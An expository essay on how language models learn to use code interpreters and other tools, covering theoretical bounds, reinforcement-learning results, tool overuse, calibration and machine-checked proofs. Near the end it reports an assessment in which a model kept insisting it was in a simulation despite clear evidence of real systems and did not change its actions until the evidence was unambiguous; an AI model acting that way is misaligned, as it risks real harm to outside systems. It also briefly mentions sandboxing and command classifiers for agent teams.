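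In Kosoy's terms, the language model is the core, the interpreter is the envelope, the program is a query and its output is an observation. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) describes a very similar loop. Its models produce thoughts (text for the model's own use), tool commands and final-answer tokens, and each command returns an observation. These models solve problems rather than collect rewards over time, so the external interface is just a question and an answer.

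In other respects the match is poor. Unlike a metacognitive agent, a language model has no explicit prior or belief about what programs output. You can ask it to guess what a program will print, but its guesses about different programs need not be consistent with each other or connected to its decision to run one. In their arithmetic experiments, Malach and colleagues excluded the tool's replies from the training objective, so they never trained those models to predict what a query would return.

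A language model learns in two ways. Training adjusts its parameters, or weights, using many examples. The weights usually stay fixed while people use the model, so during use it can learn from a program's output only while that output is in its context. A regret bound for the entire system would have to cover both kinds of learning.

A tool call can also change the world. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, writes a call as

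$$\mathrm{Exec}(d,u;s)\to(f,s'),$$

where $d$ is the tool, $u$ is the input to it, $f$ is its reply, and $s$ and $s'$ are the states of the environment before and after the call. Adding two numbers leaves the state as it was, but deleting a file doesn't. Kosoy's argument for computing first assumes that queries are harmless, so it doesn't cover calls that delete files.

A learning guarantee for a language model requires that weights producing good behaviour exist, and that the training method can find them from a reasonable amount of data. Most theorems about tools concern only whether such weights exist, that is, what a model can express.

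### Solutions within a token budget

Reinforcement learning makes a model attempt problems and raises the probability of the token sequences that led to correct answers. Wu and colleagues proved that this training can't produce a sequence that had probability zero under the original model. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, adapt this idea by considering only sequences with a probability of at least some threshold $\varepsilon$.

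They prove that a tool can add correct solutions to this set. The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that answers each new question with $m$ random bits and always gives the same answer to the same question. Suppose a solution $y^*$ includes one of these answers. A model with access to the oracle can ask for it, while a text-only model has to guess, so

$$q_{\text{text}}(y^*)=2^{-m}\,p_{\text{tool}}(y^*).$$

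If $m$ is 20 and the model with the tool produces this solution half the time, the text-only model produces it about once in two million attempts.

No program determines a random oracle's answers, so querying the oracle in this theorem is more like observing the outside world than resolving computational uncertainty. Lin and Xu regard the oracle as an idealised version of hash functions such as SHA-256. But a hash function is a short program, and a text-only model with enough space could work through it step by step.

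Their other main theorem concerns how many tokens that takes. The model has a budget of $B$ tokens for the prompt, its own text and everything that passes to or from the tool. A strategy is feasible if the model assigns positive probability to at least one way of carrying it out within the budget. A program that checks every number up to $N$ needs only a few dozen tokens, however large $N$ is, while a written account of the checks grows in proportion to $N$. So for any budget, checking every number up to $N$ is feasible only with the tool once $N$ is large enough.

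The theorem compares strategies, so a text-only model may still reach the same answer another way. For example, it can't add the numbers from 1 to ten million one by one, but it can use the formula $N(N+1)/2$. A feasible strategy may also be so improbable that the model never uses it. The budget doesn't count the interpreter's running time, so a loop of $10^{30}$ steps uses no more of the budget than a loop of ten. Kosoy's envelope would stop such a program long before it finished.

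### Adding two 200-digit numbers

Suppose a model is allowed to generate at most 1,000 tokens to add two 200-digit numbers, with one token per digit. Using long addition, it might write eight tokens per column for the digits, carries and separators. That makes 1,600 tokens, plus up to 201 to write out the sum in the usual order.

With an interpreter, the model copies both numbers into a program, using 400 tokens for the numbers and about ten for the rest of the code. The interpreter returns the sum, and the model copies it into its answer. The model generates 611 tokens in all.

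But a shorter method works without the interpreter. The model writes the sum from right to left, then copies it in the usual order. It doesn't need to write down the carries, because it can work out each one from the previous column. For example, if the digits in that column were 4 and 5, a 9 in the sum means there was no carry and a 0 means there was one.

| Method | Tokens generated | Within 1,000? |
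|---|---|---|
| Write the sum directly | 201 | Yes |
| Run a program on numbers already stored in the interpreter | 211 | Yes |
| Write the sum from right to left, then copy it | 402 | Yes |
| Copy the numbers into a program and copy the result | 611 | Yes |
| Long addition, column by column | 1,801 | No |

Writing the sum directly is difficult because its first digit can depend on a carry from the far right. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that transformers, the networks behind most language models, are very limited if they write no intermediate text. Essentially all known results place what they can compute without it within TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Addition is in this class, so the limit doesn't rule out writing the sum directly.

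A budget of 1,000 tokens therefore doesn't make the interpreter necessary for addition. The interpreter still helps because the model only has to copy digits. Suppose the model miscopies one token in 100,000 but gets one column in 1,000 wrong when it adds. It then gives the right answer 99.4% of the time with the interpreter, and about 82% of the time if it adds the columns itself from right to left.

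The token budget matters more for multiplication. The school method requires 40,000 single-digit products, while the program needs about 810 generated tokens, including up to 400 for copying the answer. The token count still grows with the length of the numbers, so the constant count that Lin and Xu give for programs applies only if the inputs and outputs are short or stay outside the context.

### Models with a fixed memory

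A transformer can access its whole context, so its working memory grows as it generates text. With unlimited intermediate text, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, so an interpreter doesn't expand what they can compute in principle. State-space models, an alternative to transformers, compress all earlier text into a memory of fixed size. This greatly reduces the computation needed to process long texts, but limits what the model can write.

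Malach and colleagues study tasks in which the number of likely answers grows without limit as the problems get longer. They prove that if a model has $n$ memory states and, for long enough problems, no set of $n$ answers covers a share $\alpha$ of the cases, then the model's error rate on those problems is at least $1-\alpha$. This holds even if the model can write any number of thoughts and make one tool call.

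When the model starts writing its answer, all its information about the problem is in its memory. If it has $s$ possible memory states and chooses its tokens deterministically, it can give at most $s$ different answers. A memory of 1,000 bits has about $10^{301}$ states, but two 400-digit numbers have more than $10^{400}$ possible sums. For randomly chosen numbers, the model is right less than once in $10^{98}$ attempts. A single call to an interpreter that returns the correct sum doesn't help, because the model's memory can't hold the whole sum while the model copies it. If the model can make many calls, it can fetch and write one digit at a time.

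Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* that a tool with a finite memory and a fixed set of commands and replies doesn't remove this limit. A larger model can do without the tool by tracking the tool's state as well as its own, which takes about as many extra bits as the tool's memory contains. But a model with an unlimited tape that it can read, write and move along one symbol at a time can simulate any Turing machine.

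They illustrate the difference with checking whether two strings of $n$ bits are equal. A model without tools needs at least $2^n$ states. With fewer, two different first strings would leave it in the same state, so it would give the same answer for both, even when the second string matches only one. With the tape, a single small controller works for every $n$.

These results are less dramatic in practice, since $2^n$ states require only $n$ bits of memory. Every real computer has finite memory, so a laptop with 16 gigabytes counts as a tool that adds nothing fundamental, although replacing it would take about 137 billion more bits inside the model. Zubić and colleagues leave the formal treatment of interpreters to future work and state that their results don't concern learning.

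### Facts stored and facts looked up

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, compare storing facts in a model's weights with looking them up in a database. If a model has $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each, there are at most $2^{bP}$ settings of its weights, and each setting can represent only one table of facts. To be able to store any possible table, the model therefore needs

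$$P\ \ge\ \frac{|\mathcal N|}{b}\sum_{a}\log_2|\mathcal V_a| ,$$

where $|\mathcal N|$ is the number of people in the table and $|\mathcal V_a|$ is the number of possible values of attribute $a$, such as birthplace. In their experiments, the four attributes have 7, 16,800, 213 and 100 possible values, or about 31 bits per person. Language models seem to store about two bits per parameter in practice, so a million people would require about 16 million parameters.

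A model that can query a database needs no more parameters to answer questions about a million people than about ten. Houliston and colleagues construct a transformer with at most eight layers that recognises which attribute the user wants, writes the corresponding query, copies the person's name into it, and then copies the database's reply.

*The Library Theorem* (2026) argues that expressivity can't explain the practical advantage of such agents, and instead counts how often a model has to read from external memory. Suppose a million records are stored in pages of 100. Finding a record takes 5,000 page reads on average if the model reads the pages in order, but about three if it uses an index with 100 branches at each level.

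The lower bound on parameters assumes that any table is possible. It doesn't apply in the same way to the outputs of a program, because a model can store the program instead of the table. *T1* (2025) overlooks this when it argues that, to check sums $a+b=c$ of numbers below $M$, a model must memorise an amount of information of order $M^3$ without a tool and none with one. A model that has learned to add digit by digit, with carrying, can check all these sums without memorising them.

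Houliston and colleagues call a set of tables "learnable" if suitable weights exist for each table, and they note that this definition ignores training. Their theorems are therefore about what a model can express. In their experiments, they trained small models with access to a database. When there were fewer than about 1,000 facts, the models memorised them anyway and did badly on new databases. With more facts, the models learned to write queries that also worked on databases they had never seen.

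### Learning from worked examples

Malach and colleagues also prove that a model with a fixed memory can learn to use a tape. For any task that a Turing machine can solve, they create training traces from the machine's runs. Each step of a trace records the machine's state as a thought, the symbol it reads as an observation, and what it writes and where it moves as commands. The learner keeps a table of what the machine does for each pair of state and symbol. A machine with 20 states and 12 symbols has only 240 pairs. Once the table includes all the pairs that matter, the learner can imitate the machine on problems of any length.

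To see how many traces this takes, let $M$ be the number of pairs. Suppose the learner ignores any pair that fewer than $2\varepsilon/M$ of the problems use at every length. Together, the ignored pairs affect fewer than $2\varepsilon$ of the problems. Each of the other pairs appears in at least $\varepsilon/M$ of the problems at some length, and there is a length $n_0$ by which this has happened for all of them. If the learner divides $m$ traces equally among the lengths up to $n_0$, it misses any particular one of these pairs with a probability of at most

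$$\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{M}\Big)^{m/n_0}\le e^{-\varepsilon m/(n_0M)} .$$

Setting this to $\delta/M$ gives $m=(n_0M/\varepsilon)\ln(M/\delta)$. With 240 pairs, $n_0=5$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.01$, about 1.2 million traces are enough. The learner then has a 99% chance of learning a model that fails on fewer than 2% of problems at every length.

The learner cannot know $n_0$. If the machine uses some rule only on numbers of fifty digits or more, five-digit examples won't reveal it. The theorem's learner also just matches strings, which isn't how people train neural networks. But with ordinary training on sums of numbers with up to five digits, a state-space model called Mamba learned to add 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the best of ten Mamba models trained with up to eight disks solved only 49% of problems with twelve.

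*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) shows that a learner that doesn't simply fill in a table can manage without more traces when the traces are longer. Longer traces do require greater accuracy per token, because one wrong token spoils a whole trace. To get 99% of 1,000-token traces right, a model that makes independent mistakes can get only about one token in 100,000 wrong. In an earlier bound by Joshi and colleagues, the number of traces grows with the logarithm of their length. The paper removes this dependence with a learner that can reconstruct the whole training sample from a small part of it.

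Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, proves a general bound. To reproduce all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new traces exactly, with probability $1-\delta$, a learner needs a number of traces of order

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $d$ is the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension, a measure of how varied the possible rules for choosing the next token are. If $d$ is 100 and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are 0.01, this is about 10,000 traces times a constant, whether each trace has a hundred tokens or a million.

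Although Li's theorem isn't about tools, it extends to a deterministic interpreter if the interpreter's output depends only on the text so far and generation always stops. One can treat this output as part of the rule for the next token. All the possible rules agree on the interpreter's tokens, so adding them doesn't increase $d$.

The theorem assumes that one of the rules produced the training traces, and it bounds the amount of data needed but not the computation. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) describes Li's learner as computationally intractable because it has to build an enormous graph for every new prompt. The paper looks for a simpler method based on bagging, which trains several models on random samples of the data and combines their predictions.

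### From learning to reward

A bound on a model's mistakes can imply a bound on its lost reward. Suppose problems are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If a model exactly reproduces its teacher's traces on 99% of problems, its average reward per problem is at most 0.01 below the teacher's.

That isn't yet a regret bound, because the best policy may earn much more than the teacher. In the game where passing earns 0.6 and running each program earns 0.9, a teacher who always passes produces a student who does the same, and both earn 0.3 less than they could. The traces must also come from someone who already knows which programs to run, whereas Kosoy's agent has to find this out for itself.

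Without a teacher, the model can learn by trial and error. If it writes a successful program once in a million attempts, it needs about a million attempts to get its first reward. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026), which studies models that process images as well as text, gives a generalisation bound for models trained this way to use tools. The bound limits how much worse a model does on new problems than in training, and its complexity term grows linearly with the depth of the tool calls. A model that does badly in training and on new problems can still satisfy the bound.

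*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) gives a condition for when a call is worthwhile. If a correct answer is worth $R$, the model should call the tool when

$$\Delta P>\frac{\lambda}{R}\,\Delta C,$$

where $\Delta P$ is the increase in its chance of being right, $\Delta C$ is the extra cost, and $\lambda$ converts cost into reward. If the tool raises that chance from 60% to 95%, the call is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 35% of the reward. This is the value of computation applied to a single call. The formula directly concerns reward but takes the probabilities as given, while an agent with a learning guarantee would have to learn them well enough to choose its calls.

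One way for an agent to learn which tools to call is to treat each tool as a lever on a slot machine, as *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) recommends. With $K$ levers, standard bandit algorithms have an average regret of about $\sqrt{K/N}$ after $N$ pulls, ignoring constants and logarithms. An agent choosing among ten tools can reach an average regret of 0.1 after about 1,000 calls. If every 50-bit program is a separate lever, the agent needs about $10^{17}$ calls to reach the same regret. To need fewer, it has to use each result to learn about many other programs, but the survey lists limited generalisation even across tools among the remaining difficulties.

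## Do language models run code when they should?

Early methods gave a language model little choice about when to run code. In 2022 Luyu Gao and colleagues introduced program-aided language models, which answer a question by writing a program and leaving the calculation to an interpreter. Wenhu Chen and colleagues proposed a similar method that year. According to *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026), this approach made models more reliable on mathematical and algorithmic tasks. In 2023 Timo Schick and colleagues presented Toolformer, which let the model decide when and how to call a tool. Researchers then mostly trained models to imitate worked examples that contained tool calls. Since 2025 they have increasingly used reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error when code helps. *The Landscape of Agentic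 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) already described reasoning with tools as a baseline feature of advanced models.

### Learning by trial and error

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model in two stages. The model first imitated solutions in which code and its output replaced manual calculations. It then attempted mathematical problems, running code as it went, and received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The reward included no penalty for running code and no bonus for code that ran without errors.

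The test was AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year, and the scores are averages over 32 attempts.

| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.7% | not reported |
| Imitation only, with code | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without code | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Both stages, with code | 67.0% | 49.3% |

The full version needed 400 steps of reinforcement learning, while the version without code had 1,080. Much stronger models exist now, but the comparison shows how much this one gained from learning to use an interpreter.

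Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, left out the imitation stage and allowed one program per answer. Their model with 7 billion parameters solved 43.3% of the 2024 problems, 14 percentage points more than the same kind of training without code. That is a lead of about four problems out of 30. Over five benchmarks its scores average 56.1%, compared with 47.4% for an existing model of the same size that also ran code. (The paper gives the first average as 62.1%, which doesn't match the five scores.)

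Both models learned to repair their own programs. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, the interpreter returned an error because the function "greedy" wasn't defined, and the model rewrote the program to define it. The training data contained no explicit examples of such repairs. In an example from *ToRL*, the model solved a problem in words, checked the result with a program and corrected its answer when the two disagreed. These are selected examples, and neither paper counts how often a model corrects a wrong answer this way.

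The models also came to run code almost all the time. In *ToRL*, the share of answers containing code rose from 40% to 80% within 100 steps, and in *ReTool* it reached nearly 98%. This is to be expected when the reward includes no penalty for running a program, because it is then worth running one whenever its output might improve the answer. Running code did slow training, however. A training step in *ToRL* took 118 seconds without code, 237 seconds with one program per answer and 288 with two. The second program raised average accuracy by about two points. Li and colleagues also tried penalizing code that failed to run, but it didn't help. They suspect that the penalty encouraged programs that were too simple to be useful.

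Like Malach and colleagues, both teams excluded the interpreter's output from the training objective, so they didn't train either model to predict what a program would return. Li and colleagues did this to keep the model from memorising particular outputs.

More recent experiments show the limits of this kind of training. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) sampled 16 answers to each problem at different points in training. Reinforcement learning mainly increased the number of problems on which all 16 answers were correct. The model had little to learn from problems on which none was correct, although one of the versions with tools reduced the number of these problems. Training again increased the use of tools. In *AIR* (2026), which trained models to reason about images with code, long training sometimes led to excessive calls. The model's choice of tokens then became increasingly random until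 the model collapsed.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always increase tool use. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a model with a set of visual tools started training at about 0.63 calls per problem and settled between 0.10 and 0.12. Whether training increases or reduces calls probably depends on how often the tool improves the answer and how often the model called it at the start.

### Needless calls and missed calls

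*SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) defines tool overuse as calling a tool for a question that the model can answer correctly without one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did this on more than half of the questions in GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Qian and colleagues also gave two agent systems, XAgent and AgentGPT, 50 problems that needed no tools and told them to use tools only when necessary. XAgent still made 44 calls, 35 of them to its file system. AgentGPT sometimes called a code-writing tool after it had produced the answer. Such a call is useful only if its result could still change the answer. Both systems took about ten times as long as the underlying GPT model alone.

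Other models call tools too rarely. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) determines which questions each model needs a tool for. On arithmetic, two Llama models missed a necessary call in 30.1% and 39.0% of cases, while Qwen3-8B made needless calls in 38.2%. But on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen3-8B missed necessary calls more often (17.9%) than it made needless ones (13.2%). A general instruction to call tools more or less often would therefore help this model on one task and harm it on the other.

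*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models' decisions to call a tool against the rule that a call is worthwhile only if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. The study ran seven models on six tasks, three with web search and three with a calculator. Each model answered every question once without the tool and once with it, and the difference in score is the benefit of the call. Each model then chose for itself whether to call the tool. The table gives results for a task in which models used web search to describe people, places and other things from real chats. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the share of questions on which the model searched is in brackets.

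| Model | Never calls | Always calls | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither chose when to search. GPT-OSS chose fairly well. It searched on 30% of the questions, which raised the score by 0.11, or about 0.37 per search. Searching on the other 70% as well would have added only 0.04, or about 0.06 per search. If each search carries a penalty between about 0.06 and 0.37 on the same scale, the model's own choices are better than both always searching and never searching. With no penalty, it should search every time. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have in hindsight, but gained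 nothing measurable from searching.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the hindsight scores are higher than any model could achieve by choosing in advance whether to use a tool. Suppose a tool is useless and a model answers each question correctly half the time by luck, with or without it. Someone who sees both attempts and picks the better one will score 75%. Such luck may explain some of the gap between GPT-5.5's 0.85 and the hindsight score of 0.94, because the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

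Tool calls can also make answers worse. Searching worsened 32% of GPT-OSS's answers in cases where it scored high without searching, and improved 44% where that score was low or medium.

A model's internal activity indicates when it needs a tool more accurately than its behaviour does. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained a simple classifier on this activity, recorded just before the model starts to write. Given one question that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The models' written reasoning about whether they needed a tool was much less accurate. Using the classifier to guide the start of the answer reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

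Wu and colleagues had similar success with a classifier that predicts whether a model needs help, and used it to allocate a limited number of calls among questions. They were much less successful at predicting whether a call would help. They explain that need depends only on the model and the task, whereas benefit also depends on what the tool returns. To predict benefit, an agent therefore needs beliefs about the outputs of programs it hasn't run, which is what the theory of metacognitive agents is about.

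### Teaching models to make fewer calls

Training that rewards only correct answers seems to make overuse worse. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, models trained this way called tools 65% more often than other open models. On easy questions the models averaged 0.93 calls, and access to tools lowered their scores by 3% to 14%.

*SMART* addressed this by training models on worked examples that split a problem into steps and label each step as needing a tool or not, with a reason. The trained models made 24% fewer tool calls, and their performance improved by more than 37%. On GSM8K and another unfamiliar test, they kept their accuracy with a fifth of the calls. However, GPT-4o wrote the labels, using the original data as a guide, while the trained models were from the Llama and Mistral families. A label can therefore be wrong for a particular model, because the step may be easier or harder for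 that model than the label implies.

A method called OTC includes the number of calls in the reward. *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently* reports up to 68.3% fewer calls at comparable accuracy, especially for larger models. It also reports an increase of up to 215.4% in "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls. This measure can rise even when an agent becomes less accurate. Suppose one agent answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with 100 calls, and another answers 60 correctly with 20 calls. The second is almost four times as productive, but it gets 20 fewer answers right and saves 80 calls, so it is better only if a correct answer is worth less than four calls.

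Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, found a flaw in simply subtracting a penalty for calls. Their training method compares several answers to the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a model gives four correct answers, three without code and one with a program that incurs a penalty of 0.04. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.96, with an average of 0.99 and a standard deviation of about 0.017. The last answer's adjusted reward is

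$$\frac{0.96-0.99}{0.0173}\approx-1.7 ,$$

so training makes this correct answer less likely. A penalty a hundred times smaller would have the same effect, because the standard deviation would shrink too. Once a model gets a type of problem right every time, the number of calls is the only thing left for it to learn from.

Fang and Sun therefore calculate the adjustment for calls separately and limit its size, so that it can't outweigh the reward for correctness. They apply it only to correct answers on problems that the model solves more than a fifth of the time. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.02 calls per problem on GSM8K instead of 0.83, and its accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On AIME 2024 it still made 1.45 calls per problem, down from 2.02, and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%. On AMC 2023, another competition, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 72.3%. When Fang and Sun blocked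 all tools, the model outscored the ordinary version on AIME 2024 by 4.8 points, so it had learned to do more of the work itself.

This is close to optimal by the value of computation, since the model almost stops running programs where they rarely change the answer. But the designer chooses the size of the penalty rather than deriving it from the resources a call uses. The penalty is also the same for every call, whether the program takes a millisecond or an hour, so it doesn't favor faster programs.

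### What models do with the output

A program's output should change an agent's mind by an amount that depends on how reliable the program is. Suppose a model's own arithmetic is right 80% of the time and its programs are right 95% of the time, with independent errors. If the two give different answers, and two wrong answers are never the same, the probability that the program is right is

$$\frac{0.95\times0.2}{0.95\times0.2+0.05\times0.8+0.05\times0.2}\approx79\% .$$

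If the model's programs are right only 70% of the time, the same calculation gives 32%, and the model should usually keep its own answer. An error message makes a mistake obvious, but a faulty program can also run normally and print a wrong number.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied how tools affect a model's confidence. A small model gave its answer and its confidence in three conditions: without tools, with tools, and after reinforcement learning with tools. The comparison covered only questions it got wrong in all three. On AIME 2024, its average confidence was 97% without tools, 92% with a code interpreter and 87% after training. With web search, its confidence on a set of factual questions rose instead, from 88% without tools to 90% with search and 95% after training.

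Xuan and colleagues suggest that an interpreter's definite feedback limits the model's confidence, while noisy search results make it overconfident. The experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the task, because the model used code only for mathematics and search only for factual questions. The model's confidence in its wrong answers was also still very high, at 87%. Without training, access to code lowered the model's score on AIME 2024 from 12.2% to 4.4%, so part of the drop in confidence may reflect programs that visibly failed.

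One can train a model to report its confidence more accurately. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, one of the rewards that Xuan and colleagues tested is

$$c-\tfrac13(q-c)^2 .$$

For a given answer, the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true probability of being right. A correct answer gets at least 2/3 and a wrong one at most 0, so the model can't gain by choosing a wrong answer and admitting that it is wrong. The best reward tested of this general kind shrank the gap between confidence and accuracy by up to 68% in search tasks, while accuracy stayed competitive.

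Agents that take many steps are overconfident too. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of asking an agent how likely it is to succeed, and all three produced estimates above the actual success rate. The estimates were still useful for ranking tasks by their likelihood of success. They are less useful for deciding whether to run another program, because an agent that overestimates its chance of being right will underestimate the benefit of checking.

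An agent can also interpret an output in a way that suits its task. In September 2026 Anthropic published an alignment assessment of security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the real internet, so programs run in the tests could affect outside systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, although there was clear evidence that it wasn't, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. Researchers later showed individual tool outputs from its run to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system than the model had been during the run. With clearer evidence, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm, but it didn't meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

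### A proof checker as the external computer

Machine-checked mathematics is a strong recent example of AI agents learning from an external computer. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, in 129 pages written for mathematicians. Dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of the argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* dates the work to 7–17 August.

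In Kosoy's terms, Lean is the envelope and each attempted proof is a query. If Lean accepts a proof, the agents can rely on the statement in later proofs. If Lean rejects it, the attempt failed, but the statement may still be true. The agents proved 30,300 theorems this way and used 29,500 of them in the final proof, which is 13 million lines long. They wrote about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem.

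Ordinary program runs could not have settled the question, because they can check only finitely many of the infinitely many combinations of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$. Despite Kosoy's doubts about theorem-proving, agents can now use formal logic on a very large scale, at least when people have already worked out the argument. Anthropic also reports that Claude appears to use partly finished Lean proofs to test its hypotheses when it works on new results, much as it uses numerical simulations.

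Besides reliable answers, the agents needed a way to choose what to prove next. In their first attempts, they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records how each statement depends on smaller ones, so agents can look up which unproved statements are ready to work on. It also stores a plain-language description of each statement, which helps agents find and reuse earlier results. A researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents which parts to prioritize.

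In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. One lead agent and 999 helpers used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. They finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many tokens as the first run and producing a proof one-seventh as long. But they used a newer model and had a considerable head start, including a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first proof, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the saving came from choosing better queries. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access, and a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran.
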